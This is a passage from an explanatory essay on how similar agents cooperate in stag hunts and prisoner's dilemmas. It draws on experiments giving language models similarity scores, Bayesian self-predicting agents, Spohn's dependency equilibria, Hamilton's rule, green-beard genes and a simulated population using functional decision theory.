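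Five of the models also played a stag hunt that paid 5 when both players hunted stag. The models already hunted stag often without a score, so the scores affected their choices mainly when the scores were low. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than with no score, but still at least half the time.

Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning with a number b, the probability that if one player switches strategy, the other makes the same switch. If both players are hunting hare and joint stag pays 5, switching to stag has an expected payoff of 5b, so joint hare is stable only if b is at most 3/5. With the standard payoff of 4, the limit is 3/4. Joint stag is stable at every b, so above the limit it is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Kundu and colleagues present this as a description of how models behave and acknowledge that a causal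 decision theorist would reject it as a standard of rationality.

A score of 60% doesn't determine the match probability, because the hunter must also judge what its partner does in the other 40% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models treated a partner who didn't match them as a defector. The stag hunt has no dominant act to assign to such a partner. As with partners who may or may not be copies, a 60% chance of a match justifies hunting stag only if an unmatched partner hunts stag with probability above 0.375.

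The wording also affected cooperation. When the researchers described the same figures as percentages of difference, Gemma 4 cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. In other work from 2026, models were not given an explicit score and had to infer their similarity from records of past play.

### What the number measures

A measure of how much two networks differ could compare their weights, their behaviour across many inputs, or only their behaviour in the decision at hand. Weights are a poor guide to behaviour because two networks that compute the same function can have very different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. A tiny change in the weights can also reverse a close decision.

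Measuring the average difference in behaviour comes closer to what the forum participant wanted. If two hunters act differently on one input in a million, their average difference is negligible, and each can rely on the other as long as neither knows which input is the exception. But if this stag hunt is the exception, that average is misleading. Kollin's argument involves a similar problem, where two approximations of a decision theory might agree on the stag hunt and differ elsewhere, or differ there and agree elsewhere.

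Measuring only the present decision avoids irrelevant differences, but it gives a difference of zero for two hunters that will both take the hare whatever happens. A hunter also needs to know how its partner would respond to other scores. The networks' test points covered these responses, so a network couldn't stop cooperating with near-copies without raising the score its partner saw. If the test had used unrelated tasks, a designer could have changed the network's behaviour in the game without changing its score. That would encourage cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt, where a hunter gains nothing by fooling its partner.

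Kundu and colleagues computed scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers on existing tests, and found that the choice of test can determine whether the models cooperate. The models played a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They agreed often on moral dilemmas, and with the resulting scores they mostly cooperated, for an average payoff of 1.73. They agreed much less on a very hard academic exam, and with those scores they almost always defected, for an average of 1.02. Neither test measures how the models play the game.

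The source of a score had little effect on the models' choices, even when the prompt told them to think hard about it. Some scores came from coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either player. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that trusts a random score makes a mistake. In a stag hunt, the score might still help as a shared signal, because two hunters that see the same meaningless 90% and act on it will each get 4. If only one of them believes the score, it may hunt stag alone.

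## Learners that treat their own choice as evidence

A hunter that receives no similarity score must learn from experience how similar it is to its partner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that could do this. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so choosing an action can change what they expect a partner to do. The paper is purely theoretical, and its main example is the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt calculations below extend its method.

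### Agents that predict themselves

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to possible environments and updates them on what it observes. Its own policy is not part of any environment. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes". A universe λ is a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and observations, so it describes the agent's behaviour along with everything else. If w(λ) is the weight the agent gives to universe λ, its overall prediction is the mixture

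ρ(history) = Σ w(λ) × λ(history)

The agent updates twice in each round. When it takes action a after history h, it multiplies the weight of each universe λ by λ(a | h)/ρ(a | h), which increases the relative weight of universes that assigned the action a higher probability. It then updates on its next observation in the usual way.

The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it. It uses ρ(e | h, a), the probability of observation e given the history h and the action a, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. The paper requires every action to have positive probability after every history, and calls this a grain of uncertainty.

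The agent's action is evidence about its partner only if its beliefs about the two are coupled. Beliefs are decoupled if the weight w(λ) of every universe λ equals w(π)w(ν), where π is the universe's policy and ν is its environment, which includes the partner. An agent with decoupled beliefs acts just like an ordinary Bayesian learner. The paper measures coupling by log[w(λ)/(w(π)w(ν))] and calls this the degree of structural similarity. The name is slightly misleading, because a belief that the partner tends to do the opposite of the agent would also count as similarity. The measure also covers the whole policy, so a high value does not imply that two programs choose the same action in a stag hunt.

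### A copy or a stranger

In the paper's main example, each agent assigns probability α to its partner having the same deterministic policy, and 1 − α to the partner's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution. For a single stag hunt, this gives the formula for partners who may or may not be copies, q = r + (1 − r)p, with r = α. The agent's choice of stag is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves r unchanged. But if the partner is a copy, the choice rules out, for both hunters, every policy that would have returned hare.

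With r = 0.8 and p = 0.5, stag is worth 3.6. Suppose the agent first compares its answers with its partner's on some practice problems. Because of recording errors, a copy appears to agree only 90% of the time, while an independent program appears to agree 70% of the time. Each disagreement multiplies the odds that the partner is a copy by 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, and each agreement multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

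| Practice results | r | q | Value of stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| One disagreement | 0.57 | 0.79 | 3.14 |
| Two disagreements | 0.31 | 0.65 | 2.62 |
| Two disagreements, then four agreements | 0.55 | 0.77 | 3.10 |

Stag is the better choice only while r is above 0.5, so two disagreements are enough to make the agent hunt hare. The disagreements haven't lowered its estimate of its partner's willingness to hunt stag, since p is still 0.5. If p were 0.8, the disagreements wouldn't matter, because stag would be worth 3.2 even if the agent were certain its partner was a stranger.

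In the paper's own example, the agents have deterministic policies and see the same history without errors, so a single round in which they act differently proves that they are not copies.

### Copies that have to discover that they are copies

The two agents in the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma are identical but don't know it. Each cares only about the current round, so earlier rounds matter only for what the agents can learn from them. If α is at most 1/2, both begin by defecting. Each joint defection is then evidence that they are copies, because an agent that wasn't a copy might have cooperated.

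Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect forever against a partner that also defects. After many joint defections, r approaches α/(α + (1 − α)m). Cooperation has the higher expected utility when r exceeds 1/2, so the agents eventually switch to cooperating permanently if α > m/(1 + m). Otherwise they defect forever. With m = 0.2, they switch only if α exceeds about 0.17.

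In the stag hunt, let m be the probability that a policy would hunt hare forever against a partner that does the same. After a long run of hares, a stranger is almost certain to hunt hare again, so p is close to 0 and r has to exceed 3/4. Two copies are sure to try stag eventually if α > 3m/(1 + 3m), which is 0.375 when m = 0.2. They may try it earlier if strangers are likely enough to switch. Copies that start out pessimistic can need a stronger initial belief that they are similar than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, because a hunter who wrongly chooses stag loses 3 for a possible gain of 1.

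Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple explanations supports a high α, since describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much code as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that the Solomonoff prior, a standard formal version of this preference, always produces coupled beliefs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, programs built from the same subroutines can have arbitrarily high structural similarity. This last result is encouraging for partners who aren't exact copies, but it does not show that two particular programs that share a subroutine will both hunt stag.

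### What the learners converge to

The paper defines two main kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one when the agent evaluates actions by conditioning on them, and its beliefs correctly predict what happens. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can be wrong.

An embedded equilibrium replaces those untested beliefs with a "dependency distribution", which specifies what the other agents would do if this agent acted differently. It might reflect a designer's rule that all agents must share parameters. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the dependency distribution allows only matching acts, because an agent considering defecting must expect its partner to defect too.

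In the stag hunt, joint stag is an embedded equilibrium whatever the dependency distribution, because hare never yields more than 3. Joint hare is an embedded equilibrium only if the distribution gives the partner at most a 3/4 chance of hunting stag when the agent does, so it is ruled out when the two choices always match. The definition takes the distribution as given, so anyone applying it to programs that are merely similar has to supply the right probability.

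The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. It assumes a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. The grain of truth holds if each agent gives positive prior probability to the universe it inhabits, including its own behaviour and its partner's. Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their predictions may be off by up to ε. If the agents also share the same mixture ρ, their play comes within ε of an approximate embedded equilibrium. With decoupled beliefs, their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium instead.

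None of these results guarantees a good equilibrium, and two hunters who always hunt hare can satisfy the main theorem. The equilibrium guarantee rules out almost no behavior if the agents see only part of what happens or have to learn their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies then form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, a hunter might believe that hunting stag would be a sign of living in a universe with terrible rewards, and so never hunt stag and never find out whether the belief is true. The researchers acknowledge that treating actions as evidence could make such traps worse.

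The grain of truth is also hard to achieve, because an agent's list of universes must include some that contain agents reasoning about the same list. The paper constructs such lists using reflective oracles and a related device of its own. The resulting agents are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle, so even agents with different programs need to share an important component before they meet.

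### Dependency equilibria

Embedded equilibria draw on an idea that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had in the 1980s and set aside because he doubted that it made sense. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts from a joint distribution P over both players' acts, which may contain any correlation. P is a dependency equilibrium if every act a that a player takes with positive probability does at least as well as every alternative a′, when the player conditions on each:

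Σ P(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) u(a′, b)

The sums run over the partner's acts b, and u is the player's payoff. The same condition applies to the partner. Probabilities conditional on an act are undefined when the act has probability zero. Spohn therefore requires P to be the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every combination of acts a positive probability, and he applies the inequality in the limit.

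In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers disobeying a signal keeps the same beliefs about the partner, so correlated equilibria never include mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas dependency equilibria do.

The dependency equilibria of the stag hunt can all be worked out. If a hunter takes both acts with positive probability, the acts must be equally good, so the partner must hunt stag 3/4 of the time when this hunter does. Let x be the probability that both hunt stag. Each hunter then hunts stag alone with probability x/3, and both hunt hare with probability 1 − 5x/3, so x can be at most 0.6. In the only other dependency equilibrium, both hunt stag with certainty.

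| Joint stag | First hunter alone | Second hunter alone | Joint hare | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Joint hare qualifies because Spohn requires only that *some* suitable sequence approaches it. In one sequence, the hunters rarely hunt stag and do so independently, so a hunter who considers stag expects to be alone, and the inequality holds. In another that also approaches joint hare, they rarely hunt stag but always do so together, so stag is worth 4 and the inequality fails. Because the first sequence is enough, the definition allows stag but does not require it.

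This reflects Spohn's general result that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a dependency equilibrium, and so is any fixed pair of acts that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a slightly stricter definition for acts with probability zero excludes some Nash equilibria. Spohn considers a dependency equilibrium most attractive when no other dependency equilibrium improves on it. This criterion would favour stag, but it adds a principle much like payoff dominance.

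*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* describes simple rules for revising beliefs that can lead players to a common dependency equilibrium, though it may not be the best one. For larger groups, *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) covers cases between complete independence and complete dependence, which might arise if two hunters were copies and a third was a stranger.

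Spohn's dependency equilibria allow correlations that independently acting programs can't produce. Two hunters that randomise separately cannot hunt stag together 60% of the time and never both hunt hare. They would need a shared signal. Meulemans and colleagues treat dependency equilibria as a special case of embedded equilibria with such a signal.

One objection is that each player's act seems to cause the other's. Spohn replies that a common cause may have produced both players' states of mind, and that the players can maintain or break this "entanglement". This reply works better for the stag hunt than for the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who could break the entanglement alone would gain by doing so.

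### Ignorance and its loss

Oesterheld argued in 2017 that an agent's own choice is stronger evidence about others when the agent knows little about them. He was considering cooperation with agents too far away to observe or affect. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses dependency equilibria to model this kind of cooperation. Its equilibrium concepts require all players to share beliefs about how others will act, which excludes partners with different priors.

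The fewer choices an agent has observed, the more its own choice tells it about its partner's. Suppose the hunters belong to a population that hunts stag at an unknown rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent that has seen nobody choose gives its partner a 0.5 chance of hunting stag, which rises to about 0.67 if it conditions on hunting stag itself. If it has already seen eight other hunters, four of whom hunted stag, conditioning on hunting stag itself raises the chance only from 0.5 to about 0.55.

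Complete ignorance does not justify choosing stag, however, because a match probability of 2/3 makes stag worth only 2.67. If an agent has seen two other hunters choose stag, the probability that its partner will do the same is exactly 3/4 before the agent counts its own choice of stag as evidence and 0.8 afterwards, so stag is worth 3.2. The agent's own choice raises the probability less than it did under complete ignorance, but the increase is now enough to make stag the better choice.

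Learning about a partner can also remove the correlation completely, as happened to the agent that simulated its predictor. A hunter that knows its partner's move doesn't need the correlation, because it can match that move.

More information can still leave both hunters worse off. Suppose both began with r = 0.8 and would have hunted stag, but then found the two disagreements in the practice results. Both now hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4, even if the disagreements came from recording errors.

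An agent can also lose the correlation by learning about itself. After hunting hare many times, it may be almost certain that it will hunt hare again, so what hunting stag would indicate about its partner depends on a few unlikely universes. Suppose it assigns weight 0.01 to universes in which both copies now switch to stag, and 0.02 to universes in which it hunts stag by accident while its partner hunts hare. Then q is 1/3 and stag is worth 1.33, although the agent is nearly sure that its partner is a copy.

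Accepting this style of reasoning does not by itself correlate two people's choices either. Each person conditions on their own choice, but the reasoning does not determine how much that choice reveals about anyone else. For example, the identical agents with a low α both reason evidentially, and both defect forever. Two people who accept the reasoning may still differ in how far they trust strangers or how they judge the odds, and those differences may decide whether they hunt stag. Spohn makes a related criticism of the "mirror principle", which holds that people in the same situation act alike. Joint defection satisfies that principle just as well as joint cooperation.

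### How far this is functional or updateless reasoning

Meulemans and colleagues say their agents achieve much of what functional decision theory aims for without its counterpossibles. An agent that is unsure which policy it has can treat "I hunt hare" as describing some of the possible universes it might be in. They set functional decision theory itself aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current prediction models.

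The agents are not updateless, because they condition on each observation and then on a physical act instead of choosing a policy by their prior. In the coin-toss problem with the $100 payment, such an agent would refuse to pay after seeing that it had lost the toss.

These learners also have difficulty with numbered copies. A copy that reads "1" can draw conclusions about the copy that reads "2" only if it believes that a policy's outputs on the two numbers are correlated. Suppose it thinks that the shared policy ignores the number with probability g, and that otherwise the other copy is equally likely to choose either act. Then q = g + (1 − g)/2, and it hunts stag only if g exceeds 1/2. UDT1.1 doesn't need this belief because it chooses both outputs together.

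A supporter of the causal variant would accept part of this reasoning. If the partner may be running the same function on the same input, setting that function's output affects both hunters, so r counts in full. The causal variant therefore gives stag the same values in the practice-problem example. The supporter would reject the inference from the population of hunters, because the agent's choice doesn't affect how often others hunt stag. For an agent that has seen nobody choose, the partner's chance of hunting stag would then stay at 1/2, and stag would be worth 2.

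Meulemans and colleagues object that an agent inside the universe doesn't intervene on it from outside, so treating its acts as outside interventions discards evidence and makes its predictions less accurate. This is a good reason for an agent to use its own behaviour as evidence when predicting a partner, but it is less clearly a reason to choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. An agent that conditions on its acts would also pay the blackmailer in the termite problem, and functional decision theory was designed to avoid paying.

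One of the paper's examples supports the causal side of this argument. An ordinary Bayesian learner, which doesn't include itself in its model, gives probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it comes to cooperate if α is above the same threshold as for the self-predicting agent. It falsely believes that its act causes its partner to cooperate, but because its partner cooperates every time, it never sees evidence against this belief.

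## Relatives and green-beard genes

Natural selection can favor animals that are correlated with their partners, even if none of them reasons about the correlation. A gene may make its carrier help a relative, which often carries the same gene. Biologists measure this similarity with a single number, r. If programs had a comparable number, a hunter could judge how far to rely on a partner that is similar but not identical.

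### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton published the basic result in 1964. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and benefits its partner by b, both measured in offspring. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two. The helper may leave fewer copies of the gene, but the relative it helps may leave more. As *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains, it makes no difference whose body the copies come from.

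Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, define relatedness as a difference between two probabilities:

r = Pr(partner has the gene | actor has it) − Pr(partner has the gene | actor lacks it)

r is the excess chance that a carrier's partner also carries the gene, and it ranges from 0 when animals pair at random to 1 when carriers meet only carriers. Older work defined r as the chance that two relatives share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, the gene spreads when full siblings help each other (1/2 × 3 = 1.5 > 1) but not when grandparents help grandchildren (1/4 × 3 = 0.75 < 1).

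The two definitions agree in simple cases. Suppose 60% of a population carries the gene. A carrier's sibling inherits the same copy half the time and otherwise resembles a random member of the population, so it carries the gene with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The probability for a non-carrier's sibling is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the difference is 0.5.

### Why the simple rule fails in the stag hunt

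The simple rule assumes that helping has the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does. This is true of Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, where switching to cooperation always costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. A gene for cooperating therefore spreads there if r exceeds 1/2.

In the stag hunt, the effects of switching from hare to stag depend on what the partner hunts. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter who switches loses 3 and the partner gains nothing. If the partner hunts stag, the hunter gains 1 and the partner gains 4.

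Okasha and Martens cover games like this by adding a bonus d when both partners cooperate. If x is the frequency of cooperators, cooperation spreads when

rb − c + d[r + (1 − r)x] > 0

Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the stag hunt doesn't change which type has more offspring, and the game then fits their form with b = 0, c = 3 and d = 4. The condition becomes

r + (1 − r)x > 3/4

The same result follows from counting pairs. Let s be the chance that a stag hunter's partner hunts stag, and h the chance that a hare hunter's partner does, so that r = s − h. Every mixed pair contains one hunter of each type, so x(1 − s) = (1 − x)h. Replacing h with s − r gives s = r + (1 − r)x, which is the formula for partners who may or may not be copies, with the frequency x in place of p. Stag hunters average 4s and hare hunters always get 3, so stag hunting spreads when s exceeds 3/4.

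| Relatedness r | Frequency of stag hunters needed for stag to spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.75 |
| 0.25 | above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 0.7 | above 0.17 |
| above 0.75 | any |

When a stag-hunting gene is rare, x is close to 0, so the gene spreads only if r exceeds 3/4. Full siblings fall short of this, and a rare stag hunter paired with its sibling averages 2, compared with 3 for hunting hare. But if the gene reached more than half of the population, it would take over. Evolution can therefore get stuck at hunting hare, just as two rational players can.

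Hamilton's rule still holds in the stag hunt if the benefit B and cost C are average effects in the current population. Among siblings, when 20% of the population hunts stag, B is 1.6 and C is 1.4, so rB is 0.8 and stag declines. When 80% hunt stag, B is 2.4 and C is 0.6, so stag spreads. The rule is exact in this form, but one has to recalculate B and C as the population changes. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* traces much of the dispute over whether the rule can fail to different ways of defining costs and benefits.

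### Asking what would happen if the partner did likewise

Evolution can also act on what animals want, leaving them to choose how to behave. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences would survive if individuals acted rationally on them and nobody could see anyone else's. Their answer is a mixture of self-interest and a concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, an individual they call *Homo moralis* maximises

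(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent cares only about its own payoff, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if its partner did the same.

Suppose such a hunter thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability x. It values stag at 4(1 − κ)x + 4κ and hare at 3, so it hunts stag when κ + (1 − κ)x > 3/4. This is the condition for a stag gene to spread, with κ in place of r.

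Alger and Weibull's main theorem explains the match. Under certain conditions, selection favours a κ equal to the population's index of assortativity, which is the value of r when a new type is rare (1/2 for siblings). A rare mutant meets its own type with probability r and residents otherwise, so its average payoff is what a *Homo moralis* with κ = r maximises. Residents with κ = r already play a strategy that would be best for a mutant, so a mutant that behaves differently does worse.

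When κ is 1/2, as it is for siblings, a population that hunts hare and one that hunts stag can both resist mutants, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that siblings will hunt stag. Joint hare stops being an equilibrium only when κ exceeds 3/4.

Ordinary altruism is no substitute for correlation between agents. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* analyses a similar coordination game and shows that enough morality removes the worse equilibrium, while no amount of altruism does. In the stag hunt, a partner that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so even a hunter that values its partner's payoff as highly as its own has no reason to hunt stag alone.

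Okasha and Martens similarly conclude that if a player maximises its own payoff plus r times its partner's, its choices match the outcome of evolution only when costs and benefits don't depend on the partner's act. A formula that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 works whether or not they depend on it, and is the same as the *Homo moralis* formula with r in place of κ. At r = 0.8, for example, a stag gene can spread from a single family, but an altruist with a weight of 0.8 hunts hare unless it thinks its partner is more than 42% likely to hunt stag. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* objects that Hamilton meant to add only the part of the partner's payoff that the actor causes. That is a fair defence of Hamilton, but it doesn't make altruism any more useful to a hunter whose partner hunts hare.

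### Green-beard genes

Kinship is only one way for carriers of a gene to meet. Hamilton also imagined a gene that lets its carriers identify each other, and Richard Dawkins later named it after one possible mark, a green beard. *Selfish genetic elements* defines a green-beard gene as a gene, or a set of closely linked genes, that gives its carriers a visible mark, enables them to recognise the mark in others, and makes them help those who bear it. The thought experiment shows that relatedness matters at the gene for the behaviour, not across the whole genome. Two strangers with green beards are perfectly related at that gene, even if they otherwise share no more genes than is usual for the species.

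A green-beard gene for hunting stag would not need a minimum frequency to spread. If its carriers hunted stag with each other for a payoff of 4, and hare with everyone else for a payoff of 3, they would do better than hare hunters however rare they were.

Biologists long doubted that one gene, or a few linked genes, could do so much, but there is now direct evidence that they can, from the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When these single-celled organisms starve, they gather into a structure in which about 80% become spores and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) studied two neighbouring genes that vary widely between strains. tgrC1 produces the mark on the cell surface, and tgrB1 produces the receptor that recognises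 it.

They altered the receptor gene and then grew the mutants in equal mixtures with normal cells:

- When the receptor was permanently active, the mutants gathered in the regions that form the stalk. Their normal partners produced about 24% more spores than they would have among their own kind. A second mutation of this type raised the figure to 33%.
- When the receptor gene was missing, the mutants largely stayed out of the stalk. They produced over seven times as many spores as they did alone, and their normal partners produced 24% fewer.

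The mutants without a receptor cheated only on partners with the same version of the mark. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues tested two versions in every combination, using strains that were otherwise alike, so the effect is hard to attribute to general relatedness. The evidence that the helpful mutants benefited their partners is stronger than the evidence that helping reduced their own spore production, because they did not produce significantly fewer spores.

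The best-known case in animals, the red fire ant, involves harm instead of help. *Current Status of a Model System* reports that colonies with one queen contain only one class of variants of a gene called Gp-9, while colonies with several queens always include carriers of a second class. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that workers in colonies with several queens killed queens that lacked a variant of the second class, and that most of the killers carried one. Gp-9 itself may not produce the mark that workers recognize. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues that its protein is unlikely to be involved in detecting the queens' scent, so the effect may come from other genes that ants inherit along with it.

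The main threat to a green beard is an individual that has the mark but doesn't help, much like a program that falsely claims to be similar. The amoebas without a receptor are such false beards. They form very few spores on their own, which probably keeps them rare in nature.

False beards are much less dangerous in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a fraction f of marked individuals are false. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, a true bearer that meets a marked partner averages 2(1 − f), while a false one averages 3 − 2f. The false bearer always averages 1 more, so its type spreads. In the stag hunt, a false bearer hunts hare and gets 3, which it could get without the mark. A true bearer averages 4(1 − f), which is more than 3 if fewer than a quarter of the marks are false.

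A visible label can also create assortment if individuals use it to choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) replaces Alger and Weibull's fixed matching process with this kind of free choice. It finds that in every stable outcome, individuals pair only with others who share their label, even when the label doesn't fully reveal their preferences.

### A chance of exact sharing or a partial link

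The r of 1/2 between siblings describes how often they share a gene, not how strongly the gene links their behaviour when they do. If the gene is rare, about half of a carrier's siblings have an exact copy and the rest have none.

Partial overlap between programs can often be understood the same way. Two programs might share 99% of their code but differ in the one line that decides stag hunts, while two others might share only the routine that makes this decision and always act alike. The hunter needs to estimate r, the chance that its partner uses the same routine on the same inputs, and even the causal variant counts r in full.

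On this view, r measures the hunter's ignorance. A hunter that could fully analyse both programs would set r to 1 or 0. Treutlein similarly held that two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not.

Kollin's two approximators don't fit this account, because they follow the same ideal theory but make independent errors. If the theory is equally likely to recommend hunting stag or not, and each agent errs 10% of the time, the partner hunts stag with probability 0.82 when the agent does and 0.18 when it doesn't. By the definition Okasha and Martens use, r is the difference between these probabilities, 0.64, even though the chance of exact sharing is zero.

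Selection would have the same effect here as in a population where 64% of pairs were exact copies and the rest met at random, since stag hunters would meet each other equally often in both. The conditional variant also treats the two cases alike, but the causal variant hunts stag only when its partner may be an exact copy. So one can always describe a positive correlation between two similar hunters as if it were a chance of exact sharing, but the decision theory determines whether that description is good enough to act on.

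The value of r is also less stable for programs than for siblings, whose r stays at 1/2 however common the gene becomes. For the approximators, r falls from 0.64 to 0.39 if the chance that the ideal theory recommends stag rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent therefore can't measure r once for a pair of programs and reuse it in every hunt.

### Selection without deliberation

Biologists often predict behaviour by asking what a rational animal with the right goal would choose. Okasha and Martens call this the rational actor heuristic, and Grafen's formula makes it work in the games they study. But a method for predicting what evolves doesn't necessarily show how an individual should decide.

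Suppose that nearly everyone in a population hunts hare by instinct, and that partners are related closely enough for r to be 0.8. A gene for hunting stag could spread, because a carrier's partner would also have it 80% of the time. Now suppose that one hunter without the gene works this out and decides to hunt stag. Its partner probably lacks the gene too and hunts hare, so the hunter gets 0. The correlation is between carriers of the gene, and the hunter doesn't become a carrier by acting like one. Hunting stag would help only if the partner were also deliberating and tended to reach the same conclusion, and it is uncertain whether similar programs do that.

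*Homo moralis* does deliberate, but it doesn't rely on dependence either. It takes its partner's act as given and has an unusual preference about its own. With κ = 0.8, it values stag at 3.2 even when its partner is certain to hunt hare, so it hunts stag and gets 0. A functional agent that gave its partner a 0.8 chance of running the same function would switch to hare as soon as it learned otherwise, because its 0.8, unlike κ, is a belief rather than part of its preferences.

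### Functional decision theory in a simulated population

Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* combines the two kinds of process by having agents that deliberate compete to reproduce. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player's payoff was 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. Some agents used functional decision theory, some always cooperated, and some always defected. Those that always defected stood in for causal decision theory.

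Before each game, the players received a signal of each other's type that was right 90% of the time. Functional agents assumed that any other functional agent with the same signal would make the same choice. They concluded that they should cooperate when the signal indicated another functional agent and defect otherwise. When the three types were equally common, functional agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

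In each generation, agents played 100 games. The program then copied 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, removed 1%, favouring low scorers, and gave 0.1% a random new type. Functional agents came to dominate, and they also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, functional agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to win eventually.

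The functional agents also won after starting as a small minority, but only with the help of mutation. While they were rare, a signal identifying another agent as functional was still probably wrong, so they defected and earned the same as the defectors. They began to cooperate once random mutation had made the two groups about equal in size. Without mutation, the defectors kept their initial majority of about nine to one.

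Topper ran two other games. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, functional agents quickly took over. In a game where players guess two-thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal agents.

The results show that functional agents can prosper when they can recognise each other, but they provide little evidence about partial similarity, because any two functional agents in the prisoner's dilemma run the same function. The only uncertainty is whether the partner is a functional agent. A green-beard rule, "cooperate if the signal shows your own type", would have produced the same behaviour without any decision theory.

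The simulation also had no false beards, agents that give off the functional signal but always defect. Such an agent would have averaged 9.4 against functional agents, which averaged 6.7 against each other. It would also have done better than they did against the other two types. The success of functional agents therefore depends partly on which rivals Topper included.

The same design is easy to adapt to a stag hunt, which was not one of the games. Suppose half the population always hunts hare and half consists of functional agents, with a signal that is again 90% accurate. A functional agent that sees its own type's signal has a 0.9 chance of facing another functional agent, which has a 0.9 chance of seeing the right signal. The match probability is therefore 0.81, above the 3/4 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so the agent hunts stag. Functional agents average 3.12 and hare hunters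 get 3. If functional agents made up less than about 36% of the population, the match probability would fall below 3/4 and they would hunt hare too.
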